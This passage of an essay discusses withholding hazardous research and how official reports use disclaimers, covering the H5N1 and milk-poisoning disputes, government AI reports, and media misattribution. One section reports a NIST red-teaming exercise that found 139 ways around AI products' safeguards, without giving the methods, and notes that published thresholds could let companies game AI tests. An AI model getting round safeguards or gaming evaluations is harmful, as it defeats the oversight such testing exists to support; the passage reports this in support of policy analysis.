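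British courts have reached a similar result. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the government could claim the money a publisher still owed George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, for his autobiography. The book broke his promise never to disclose official information, although its contents were no longer secret. Journalists have made no such promise, and the UK relies mainly on requests when dealing with them. A committee of officials and media representatives issues standing notices about sensitive subjects, and editors may ignore them.

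### Two disputes over hazardous research

University scientists whose work is unclassified are in much the same position as journalists. Officials who consider the work hazardous can usually only ask the scientists or their journal to hold it back.

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University were about to publish a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They estimated that an attack could poison several hundred thousand people if nobody noticed the first cases in time, and that testing milk during processing could remove the threat for less than one cent a gallon.

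Three days before the planned publication date, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked the academy not to publish the paper, which he called "a road map for terrorists". The academy postponed publication and met government officials in June, but was not convinced and published the paper at the end of the month. In an accompanying editorial, the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that a terrorist could already find the important facts with a simple web search, while the analysis would help the government and the dairy industry protect the public. The health department still disagreed, and pointed out that it would have to deal with the consequences if the academy was wrong.

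Alberts responded more convincingly to the fear that the paper disclosed new facts than to the fear that it combined known ones. The case for publication was stronger because the paper also proposed an inexpensive remedy that a fairly small number of companies could adopt. No such attack followed, but these attacks were already extremely rare, so their absence is little evidence that publication was safe.

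During the H5N1 bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print results from two teams that the government had funded. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for humans in influenza research.

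In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its members thought a pandemic could be so destructive that even a small risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of printing everything. Critics replied that people who monitor wild bird flu needed the details. The journals were prepared to consider redaction if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but it did not do so in time. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries. Export controls and freedom of information law also complicated the plan.

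In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, some of it classified. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority now thought the details would not immediately enable misuse and could help with surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence.

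The board probably reversed its position partly because it had learned more about the experiments, and partly because it gave up on redaction when nobody had set up a way to share the redacted parts. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers' choice of agenda and speakers had favoured publication. The US National Institutes of Health, which ran the meeting, denied this.

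### A written record of the decision

Disputes like these are easier to settle if reviewers have to write down their reasons. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a five-part record for every decision to withhold material. The record states who could misuse the material, how and on what scale (the threat model); how plausible and how large the harm is; whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the harm; what level of disclosure the reviewers chose; and when they will reconsider. The levels are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release.

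A harmless, made-up example shows how the record works. A city council asks a contractor how people might use chatbots to cheat in a library's summer reading contest, in which children win prizes for book reviews. The contractor submits 20 fake reviews, and the librarians accept 18. The contractor's draft report includes the exact instructions it gave the chatbot.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
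| Threat model | Contestants or their parents could copy the instructions. Perhaps 50 of the 1,000 entrants would try. |
| Expected harm | Cheating is likely but the harm is small. At worst, cheats win all ten £20 book tokens, worth £200. |
| Possible mitigation | Remove the instructions from the public report and send them to the librarians. |
| Level of disclosure | Public with redactions |
| Date of re-evaluation | 1 September, the day after the contest closes |

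The redaction withholds little from readers and will probably end in September, though with only £200 at stake, a committee might reasonably decide to publish everything. If the council also wanted to remove the embarrassing figure of 18 out of 20, it would have to write down that the figure encourages cheats, and that this matters more than telling parents the contest is unreliable. That is a poor argument, and writing it down allows others to challenge it.

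Navaie puts the burden of proof on those who want to withhold, since a missing entry in the record is a reason to refuse the restriction. The record would have helped in the H5N1 case, because the board would have had to complete the entry on possible mitigation. It would then have had to ask in December whether anyone could run a system of controlled access, instead of finding out over the following months.

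Navaie would require a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If governments or companies will base decisions on the findings, he wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. The members sign a public log entry that gives the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure and the date of re-evaluation.

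A government body could adopt most of this, with some changes. The lead researcher wants credit for the work and the sponsor may want to avoid embarrassment, so neither should have a deciding vote. The reviewers should include someone, such as a hospital security manager, who can speak for the defenders who would lose the information if it were withheld. Osterholm's complaint is also a reason to let members choose some of the witnesses. Intelligence agencies often cannot name their reviewers in public, but they could give the names to a parliamentary committee or an inspector general.

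Under Navaie's proposal, outsiders can appeal against the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a restriction that has outlasted its date, whereas in the defence system appeals come from the person who asked for clearance. Only half the members of Navaie's appeal committee have to be new, so the original reviewers could still block a change. A body with no members from the first committee would be more convincing. Navaie and a second assessor tested his wider code on eight published papers and mostly agreed on the scores, but that is little evidence of how a committee would behave under pressure from a minister.

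### When hazard may be a cover

Officials can cite danger to avoid embarrassment, and authors can blame politics when officials have a real safety concern. Outsiders have trouble telling which is happening if nobody gives a reason, as with a US report on *red teaming* (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

In October 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST held a red-teaming exercise at a computer security conference in Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers chose the testers from the 30 top scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 entrants. Two teams attacked AI products that four owners had volunteered. They also assessed whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was useful for such work.

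The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an August 2025 WIRED article. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use. The organisers completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. One participant noted in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that this was in January 2025, the month of President Trump's inauguration, and told readers to draw their own conclusions.

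People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. A year after the exercise, Kennedy and colleagues still called the sponsor "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

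This evidence suggests a political motive, but it comes largely from anonymous sources. There was also a good reason to withhold part of the report, since 139 working methods would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of methods or the criticism of NIST's risk categories, which NIST could have published while sending the methods to the four owners. NIST did publish *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, which reports on a related pilot covering seven applications from five organisations. Its scenarios were much less sensitive, and included meal planning and television spoilers. The difference in how NIST treated the two reports fits either a political motive or a security concern, and a completed five-part record would have helped to choose between them.

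Officials gave reasons in a dispute over the government's framework for testing advanced AI models before release. President Trump ordered work on the framework in June 2026, and AI companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so only selected companies would know the details. The June order had already allowed officials to classify the process for deciding which models the framework covers (Fortune, 2026).

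The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September. It argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers got early access, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen groups from the left and right also called for publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly".

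The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. Despite that agreement, the government refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the officials' reasons:

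| Withheld records | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| The framework itself (7 pages) | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government advice or deliberation |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority (7 pages) | Confidential government advice or deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" with early access (46 pages) | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

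Some of these reasons are plausible. The names of the trusted partners came from companies' customer lists, and a spy might want to know who has early access to an unreleased model. If the framework contains test thresholds, publishing them could help companies game the tests. But these reasons support redacting names and thresholds, whereas the officials said they could not separate out a single passage for release. Outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments, both of which Conner (2026) lists as open questions in *The Many Open Questions*.

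The index at least gives a date, a description and a legal ground for each record, which is more than NIST gave for the red-teaming report, so Protect Democracy has something specific to contest. A judge can also read the 60 pages in private and order the government to release any part the law does not protect. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the officials' reasons as of 6 November.

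## Writing the disclaimer

After reviewers clear a text, the publisher still has to tell readers whose view it represents. Most publishers do this in one or two standard sentences near the front, but readers can seldom tell from these how far the body named on the cover endorses the findings.

A body *endorses* a text when it adopts the text's findings or recommendations as its own position. A ministry can pay for a report, print it and own the copyright without endorsing it. It can also endorse the findings but reject the recommendations.

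### What each clause does

A disclaimer can combine up to six kinds of clause. The table gives a simplified wording for each.

| Clause | Simplified wording | Mistake it prevents | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "The views are the authors' own." | Thinking that the publisher decided the content | Who chose the authors |
| Denial of official policy | "This is not government policy." | Thinking that officials have adopted the findings | Whether officials agree with them |
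| Distance from a funder | "The funder may not share these views." | Treating the text as the funder's opinion | Whether the funder saw a draft |
| No product endorsement | "Naming a product is not a recommendation." | Buying a product because a government mentioned it | Whether criticism of a product is official |
| No warranty | "We do not guarantee accuracy." | Expecting compensation for errors | Which figures are doubtful |
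| Limit on the claim | "This is not a forecast." | Applying the findings too widely | What the findings do support |

The clause on products is better suited to a journal that praises new technology than to a threat assessment, which usually names a chatbot because it failed a test. The chatbot's maker will want to know whether the government endorses the criticism.

A warranty clause, like the one in AISI's 2024 policy on evaluations, may protect a publisher from lawsuits, but it does little to help a hospital manager, who would learn more from an error range on each figure.

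Most publishers weaken their disclaimers with the words "not necessarily". If a report's views do "not necessarily" reflect a ministry's, the ministry may reject every finding or agree with all of them, so readers learn only that publication is not proof of agreement. This wording is useful to an organisation like the United Nations, which could not realistically ask 193 member states to approve each paragraph, but it does not help a bank that wants to know whether the ministry will act.

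### Four disclaimers compared

In *Algorithms and Terrorism*, UNICRI and UNCCT state that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the views of the United Nations", the Saudi government or "any other national, regional or global entities involved". Saudi Arabia is named because its "generous contributions" funded the research, according to the acknowledgements, but the disclaimer does not identify it as the funder. Neither passage reveals how much the kingdom paid or whether its officials saw a draft.

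The disclaimer says the views may not be the UN's, but the title page credits the two UN bodies and the acknowledgements name no individual writers, so readers have nobody else to attribute the views to. It covers "findings" as well as opinions, so readers cannot tell who vouches for the facts either. Yet the two bodies had the text checked at an online meeting in February 2021 with 27 representatives of governments, companies, universities and international organisations. Mentioning that meeting would have made the disclaimer more useful.

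The heads of both bodies also signed forewords. Vladimir Voronkov, a UN under-secretary-general, wrote that the report should serve as an early warning, and UNICRI's director, Antonia Marie De Meo, wrote that her institute was proud to present it. Under the United Nations' *Regulations for the Control and Limitation of Documentation* (1996), since revised, only the Secretary-General, or senior officials acting on his instructions, could sign forewords to the secretariat's publications. The regulations described the signatory as "authorized to assume responsibility for the publication". A signed foreword therefore suggests a commitment that the disclaimer seems to withdraw. The two are compatible if the officials answer for the report's quality while the UN takes no position on its conclusions, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

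The International Security Advisory Board, which advises the US State Department, uses firmer wording. Its report on AI and arms control, released in November 2023, warned that AI was likely to make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) called it a "State report" in its headline. The board's standard disclaimer, which also appears in its *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023), is that the views "do not represent official positions or policies of the Department of State" or of any other part of the US government.

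Leaving out "necessarily" makes the denial clearer, but the denial would then be false for any passage where the board recommended something that was already official policy. The disclaimer describes the board as a source of independent advice, but omits who asked for the study and what the department did with the advice. The department may not know what it will do with the advice by the day of publication, though it could promise a reply by a certain date.

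The disclaimer in The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal, has two clauses. One states that mentions of companies and products "do not imply endorsement by the US Government", and the other that the authors' views "do not necessarily reflect those of the NSA/CSS". (CSS is the Central Security Service, the NSA's military partner.) This disclaimer suits the article on detecting AI-written text, in which scientists defend a method, but not the lead article, which sets out the strategy of the NSA's own AI Security Center. Readers cannot tell which parts of the lead article are settled policy and which are its three authors' hopes.

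Another article in the issue lists only organisations as its authors, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. The clause therefore attributes the article's views partly to a government body. Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, introduces the whole issue. The editors could solve most of these problems by labelling each article as official or personal, instead of printing one disclaimer for all.

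According to the disclaimer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the text does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, but the chair "has ultimate responsibility for it". This looks contradictory, but an editor can reasonably take responsibility for a text's quality without sharing every judgement in it. Bengio vouches for the quality in his foreword, where he calls the report the most rigorous assessment available. But readers cannot tell which judgements he doubts, if any.

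The disclaimer is vaguer about governments, which it describes only as having "supported" the report's development. That could mean anything from nominating one expert to paying for everything. The UK government commissioned the report, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's notice on the advisory panel, *International AI Safety Report*, adds that the panel's members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries.

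The report is not British policy. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to accept. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest in how the report describes their products. The acknowledgements list these companies, but someone who reads only the disclaimer would not learn that they commented on a draft or that a government started the project.

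### Claiming authority, and limiting the claim

The NCSC calls its assessment team the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK, which is the opposite of a disclaimer. It also says the team provides "independent key judgements" to inform policy. The team works inside the government, so "independent" presumably means that ministers do not choose its conclusions, but the NCSC could say so directly.

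An agency that claims authority for an assessment cannot later dismiss a failed prediction as one analyst's opinion. That gives it a reason to check the text and use probability terms consistently. It may also make the text more cautious, because every judgement commits the whole agency. Claiming authority is not evidence that the judgements are right, so readers should give more weight to the agency's record.

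The UK government adopted the findings of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* but limited what readers should infer from them. According to its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report shows what AI systems can do in controlled tests and does not predict the future or offer "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, the government calls the report's picture "authoritative" and promises to use the report to inform policy decisions.

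These statements are consistent. The government vouches that the best models completed about half of the apprentice-level computer security tasks, but it does not claim that half of all such attacks on British hospitals would succeed. To estimate that, a threat assessment would have to combine the test results with evidence on which criminals have access to the models, whether they want to attack hospitals and how often the hospitals' defences would stop them.

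The limit is harder to maintain for some other findings. The press release also says that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, which sounds like a description of the world outside the tests. It repeats AISI's eight-month doubling time for the length of computer security tasks, and many readers will extend that trend into the future even though the government says it is not making a prediction.

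The government put the limitation near the end of the press release, after the headline findings and quotations from two officials, where a journalist in a hurry could easily miss it. A limitation works better next to the number it applies to, for example "half of the tasks in our tests, which were easier than attacking a defended network".

### When the rules require a disclaimer

US federal employees who write in their own time have to follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching, speaking, and writing*. They generally may not use their official title to identify themselves or to promote a book. There are three exceptions:

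- The title may appear as one of several biographical details, if it is no more prominent than the others.
- It may accompany an article in a scientific or professional journal if there is a "reasonably prominent disclaimer satisfactory to the agency". The disclaimer must state that the views do not necessarily represent those of the agency or the United States.
- People whom others ordinarily address by a rank or a general title, such as "Judge", may keep using it.

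The regulation gives the example of a doctor who has just joined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and publishes a paper based on earlier research. A medical journal may print the doctor's new title if the article includes a disclaimer, agreed with the CDC, that the paper results from independent research and does not represent the CDC's findings. This disclaimer is better than the usual wording because readers learn where the work came from.

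The same regulation forbids employees to accept outside payment for writing that relates to their official duties. An official currently assigned to study AI-assisted fraud therefore cannot sell a magazine an article about it, even with a disclaimer.

The limits on using a title apply only to private writing. The Office of Government Ethics' *References to Employee's Title and Agency* (2001) confirms that they do not cover work employees do as part of their official duties. If a manager assigns an analyst to write a threat assessment, the ethics regulation does not require a disclaimer. The agency has to decide whether a disclaimer would be true.

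Military and civilian staff of the Defense Department must also follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Department of Defense* (2023). They must add a disclaimer if they use their rank or title, write largely about a policy, programme or operation of their own agency, and have no authority to present the material as the agency's position. The disclaimer must state that the views are the author's and do not necessarily represent those of the department or its components. It must be reasonably prominent in a written text and come at the start of a talk.

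For this purpose, the Army, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency count as separate agencies, so an Army analyst who writes about an NSA programme may not need the department's disclaimer, although few readers would consider the analyst an outsider. A professional journal that printed the analyst's title on its own would still need the disclaimer in the general federal rule. The supplement also warns that an ethics check does not replace a security review.

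Under the United Nations' instruction *Outside activities* (2000), staff need permission to publish material related to the organisation's work, except in the normal course of their duties. If the publisher does not legally belong to the UN, the text must carry a fixed sentence saying that the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the UN's. This applies even if the text does not give the author's title. The UN's ethics office still listed the instruction among its governing texts in 2022.

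The UN has been less strict about its own publications. Under the 1996 instruction, a volume with signed chapters "may" include a disclaimer, whereas an earlier version used "should". The 1996 instruction also ruled out naming authors on anything written to state official UN policy. A byline therefore indicated that a text was not policy, but many other UN documents that were not policy statements also appeared without one.

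The instruction also covered the reverse of a disclaimer, in which an outsider's text became the Secretary-General's own. If a consultant drafted a report of the Secretary-General, the UN did not credit the consultant as the author, although a footnote could mention the contribution.

None of these provisions requires a publisher to tell readers who commissioned, paid for or changed a text. The American rules and the UN's rule on outside activities exist mainly to stop employees from borrowing their employer's authority. They do not address an agency that hires a contractor or appoints a panel and then wants to distance itself from the result.

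### When a disclaimer would be false

Commissioning and paying for a report does not make it false to say that the report doesn't represent the ministry's views. A ministry may want an outside opinion precisely because it might disagree with it. A security or hazard review doesn't make the disclaimer false either, if the reviewers remove an informant's name or a method of fraud and leave the conclusions alone. The ministry can also launch the report at a press conference without agreeing with it, because the launch only shows that the ministry thinks people should read it.

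The disclaimer becomes false when officials control or adopt the conclusions. Suppose a ministry commissions a report on voice fraud, its policy staff rewrite the main findings, and the minister launches it as the basis for a new law. The ministry can no longer say that the views are the authors' own, because its staff changed them. It also cannot deny that the findings are official while the minister relies on them in parliament.

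Adding "not necessarily" might make the denial literally defensible, but readers would still believe that the ministry had not been closely involved. The wording from the CDC example would be untrue, since the findings are not independent research.

A disclaimer can also contradict what an office told reviewers before publication. Under the US defence review, an office must check that an official text reflects the organisation's policy position before submitting it. If the office confirms this to the reviewers and then prints that the text does not represent the organisation's views, one of the two statements is wrong.

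Agencies can also claim too much. If an agency publishes a contractor's work as "our assessment" when nobody on its staff has checked the evidence, it misleads readers about how far they can trust the work.

A disclaimer that was true at publication can become false later. If a ministry accepts a report's recommendations six months after the launch, the online version should no longer describe them as the authors' views alone. The publisher can avoid confusion by dating the disclaimer and updating it when the official position changes.

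### A worked rewrite

Suppose an interior ministry publishes a research firm's report on telephone fraud against pensioners, with this disclaimer:

> The views in this report are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the ministry.

The ministry's files contain much more useful information. Its fraud unit chose the subject. The ministry paid €80,000 and a bankers' association paid €20,000. Officials removed two passages for safety and asked the authors to soften a criticism of the police, which the authors refused to do. The ministry has accepted two of the five recommendations. A better statement would be:

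> The Interior Ministry commissioned this report and chose its subject. The ministry paid €80,000 and the Bankers' Association paid €20,000. Three researchers at Northgate Research, named on page 2, wrote the report and decided its conclusions. Ministry officials read a draft and removed two passages that could have helped fraudsters. The authors confirm that the removals did not affect their conclusions. Officials also asked the authors to change their criticism of the police, and the authors declined. Two university statisticians checked the figures. The Bankers' Association did not see the text before publication. The ministry accepts the report's estimate of last year's losses and recommendations 1 and 3. It has not decided on recommendations 2, 4 and 5, and will reply by 1 June. The report does not predict future losses.

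A bank can now see that recommendations 1 and 3 have official support and that it should wait before spending money on the others. A sceptical reader can see that the bankers helped pay for a report about their own customers' losses but could not edit it. The sentence about the police is valuable because it shows that officials tried to change a conclusion and failed.

Officials will probably want to delete that sentence. They could replace it with "Officials commented on the draft, and the authors decided which comments to accept", which is less informative but still true. It would be false to say that the ministry was not involved in the text.

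The full statement is too long for a cover, where many readers will look first. The ministry could print one sentence under the title: "Written by Northgate Research for the Interior Ministry, which has accepted two of its five recommendations." It should use the same sentence in the press release.

If the researchers had given in and let officials rewrite the passage on the police, the disclaimer would have to change. The ministry could write: "Northgate Research drafted this report. Ministry officials revised the conclusions on policing, which are the ministry's own." The researchers would still answer for the figures, and anyone who disagreed with the passage on the police would know to complain to the ministry.

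## What readers make of disclaimers

Most people learn about an official report from a news story, so they know about its disclaimer only if the journalist mentions it. Journalists widely covered two reports on AI misuse, one that a contractor wrote for the US State Department and the UN report on terrorism by UNICRI and UNCCT. Some of the coverage of each report attributed the text to the body that had disclaimed it.

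### The Gladstone report

In October 2022 a State Department bureau that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological risks invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI, won the contract. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the contract was worth $250,000, and Gladstone delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

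The authors had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading AI companies. They wrote that the most advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". They wanted Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and suggested setting the limit just above what the best models of the day had needed. They also wanted officials to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

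On the first page of *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) are unusually clear about whose views it presents. They take responsibility for the contents and state that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the US government, leaving out the usual "necessarily" before "reflect".

TIME obtained the report early and published its story on 11 March 2024, the day the report came out. It quoted the disclaimer at the end of the story's fifth paragraph, but applied it only to the recommendations. The disclaimer on the report's first page covers all the authors' views, including the warning about extinction. The State Department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment.

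That week, an official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that it did not represent the government's views (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*). A White House spokesperson praised President Biden's executive order on AI and said the administration would keep urging Congress to pass legislation. Neither said which recommendations the government rejected, or why.

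Both stories gave the report's status accurately, but their headlines had room for only part of it. TIME's ended with "Government-Commissioned Report Says" and CNN's with "State Dept.-commissioned report warns". Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* and TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) also mentioned the sponsor's role. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) called it a government report, and WIOD's *State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat* (2024) attributed the warning to the department itself.

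The same thing happened within single articles. WIOD, a Miami radio station, correctly wrote in its first sentence that the department had commissioned the report, but three paragraphs later it wrote that the department had "compiled" it. TweakTown, a technology site, began with "commissioned by the US State Department" and soon shortened this to "The US State Department report".

The six headlines are a small and haphazard sample, but none of them mentioned that the government did not share the authors' views, and the four accurate ones could easily mislead. A reader may reasonably think that a government commissions reports on dangers it takes seriously, and then assume that it agrees with their conclusions.

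The disclaimer also left out useful facts. TIME reported that Gladstone runs briefings for officials, and that parts of its plan recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. TIME also reported that one of the three authors, Mark Beall, had left the company to start a political fundraising group for AI safety legislation, and that the group launched on the day the report came out. None of this shows that the authors were wrong, but in 2021 UNICRI and UNCCT had passed on a warning from the researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants may have an interest in alarming people about problems they are paid to solve.

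An outside expert told readers more than the disclaimer did about whether the recommendations would become policy. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. He said its existing policy used such thresholds to trigger extra reporting and other requirements, not bans.

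### A 2021 report that became news in 2025

*Algorithms and Terrorism* has a 2021 copyright date, and UNICRI's *Side Event on Counter-Terrorism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records the report's formal launch at an online UN event on 29 June 2021. Almost exactly four years later, Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, described a "new UN report" from May 2025.

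Other outlets also mistook the report for a new one. Newsmax's *UN: Terrorists Could Use AI to Weaponize Cars, Drones* (2025) described it as "released last month", and the Irish site Gript called it new. Digital Watch's *Smart machines, dark intentions* did too, although the same website had announced the launch four years earlier in *Building Knowledge on Counter-Terrorism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

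UNICRI's website may have caused the confusion. The UNICRI and UNCCT page for the report shows neither a date nor the disclaimer. One UNICRI list of publications and events dates the report to 27 August 2026, and another dates it to 21 October 2026. The website may be filling in the current date where none is stored. If it did so in May 2025, a journalist could have mistaken that date for the publication date, though this is only a guess. The Greater London Authority, the Global Center on Cooperative Security and others who cited the report in more formal documents dated it correctly.

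The UN bodies had assessed what terrorists might do with the AI of early 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but readers in 2025 would naturally assume that they had considered modern chatbots. Digital Watch added that Britain's updated counter-terrorism strategy "now reflects these growing concerns", which made a four-year-old warning look like part of a current trend.

The Business Standard headline also gave the wrong source for its main claim. The words "very likely" come from a survey of the 27 people who attended the expert meeting in February 2021. Twelve of them (44%) thought it very likely that terrorists would use AI maliciously, and the other 15 thought it somewhat likely. Koithara reported both answers in the article, but the headline attributed only the minority's answer to the United Nations. The people surveyed included representatives of NATO and the Russian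 foreign ministry, who were not speaking for the UN.

They were also less confident about some specific cases. On a scale from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely), they gave an average of 2.8 to one of the report's fictional scenarios, a drone attack, and 3.8 to another, in which terrorists used forged passports.

The UN bodies' own judgement was more cautious than the headline. In her foreword, UNICRI's director wrote that whether AI is the future of terrorism "remains to be seen". The main text describes the assessments of terrorists' intent and capability as "not entirely conclusive at present", and recommends caution so that nobody is caught unprepared. A tangled sentence nearby also seems to mean that terrorist use of AI in the near future could no longer be considered improbable. A fair headline would have been "Experts at 2021 UN meeting thought terrorists likely to use AI". But a journalist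 in a hurry would find the survey on page 11 before the fuller judgement on page 52.

The mistaken attribution persisted in an opinion piece for the British broadcaster LBC. *Robotaxis are coming to London* (Thorvaldsen, 2026) cited the warning as the UN's, without a date. Thorvaldsen wrote that the UN had called hijacked cars potential "slaughterbots", but the report, as Gript quoted it, used that word for swarms of small armed drones. Below the article, LBC printed a disclaimer that the views were the authors' and not necessarily its own, but readers did not see the UN's disclaimer.

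### Experiments on forgotten sources

Even readers who see a disclaimer may not remember it. Psychologists use the term *discounting cue* for anything that gives people a reason to disbelieve a message, such as an untrustworthy source. In the *sleeper effect*, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people stop connecting it with the cue.

The idea comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Psychologists showed some of them an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks.

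An example with invented numbers shows what later researchers looked for. Three groups rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 10.

| Group | Straight after reading | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Read the claim from a trusted source | 7 | 5.5 |
| Read the claim, then a reason to doubt it | 4 | 5 |

Persuasion normally fades, as in the second group. In the third group, doubt at first cancels the message's effect, but agreement then rises while the first group's stays the same. Psychologists call this an *absolute* sleeper effect. If the third group had started at 5 and stayed there while the second group's agreement fell, the effect would be only *relative*.

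Experiments in the early 1950s suggested that people can remember an untrustworthy source but stop thinking of it when they think about the topic. When researchers asked participants weeks later, many could still name the source, so forgetting it apparently wasn't the explanation. Similarly, an official might know that a contractor wrote the Gladstone report, yet call it "the State Department report" in a meeting.

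The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce, and a review in 1973 concluded that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. Later work identified conditions under which it appears. In 17 experiments published in 1988, researchers placed the discounting cue before or after the message, and the effect appeared mostly when the cue came after.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, all measuring people's opinions at least twice after they received a message. People who had also received a discounting cue (a reason to doubt the message) became more persuaded over time if both the arguments and the cue had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger if the cue came after the message, and if people had more ability or motivation to think about what they read. A policy adviser who studies a report's arguments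 closely may therefore be more susceptible to this effect than someone who skims it.

Research on false news suggests something similar. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) found that warning labels on fake news stories helped for a while, but that readers' political bias returned with time.

If the findings about order apply to official reports, the position of a disclaimer matters. Gladstone's disclaimer was on the first page of its report, where readers would see it before the arguments. TIME's readers reached it after four paragraphs about extinction and sweeping bans. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) offers a possible reason why order matters. Its researchers expected that people who learn early how credible a source is would build this into their understanding of events, while people who learn it late would store it separately and the link would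 weaken. They therefore waited 45 minutes before testing participants.

These findings apply only partly to official disclaimers. The experiments gave people a reason to doubt the message, such as a dubious source or a statement that the message was false. The disclaimer "This is not government policy" does not give readers such a reason, because a claim can be true whether or not a ministry accepts it.

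Most of the experiments also measured whether people agreed with the message, but a disclaimer is meant to affect whose view they think it is. Someone could be fully convinced by Gladstone's arguments and still know that the State Department had not adopted them.

Kumkale and Albarracín also included only experiments in which the cue had worked as intended, so they left out studies from three reports because participants had trusted the source that was supposed to seem unreliable. Readers of a government-commissioned report may react in the same way, since the sponsor's name makes the text look more credible even though the disclaimer is meant to distance the sponsor from it. The influence of a trusted source also tends to fade, so readers might eventually forget both the department and its disclaimer and remember only the report's warning.

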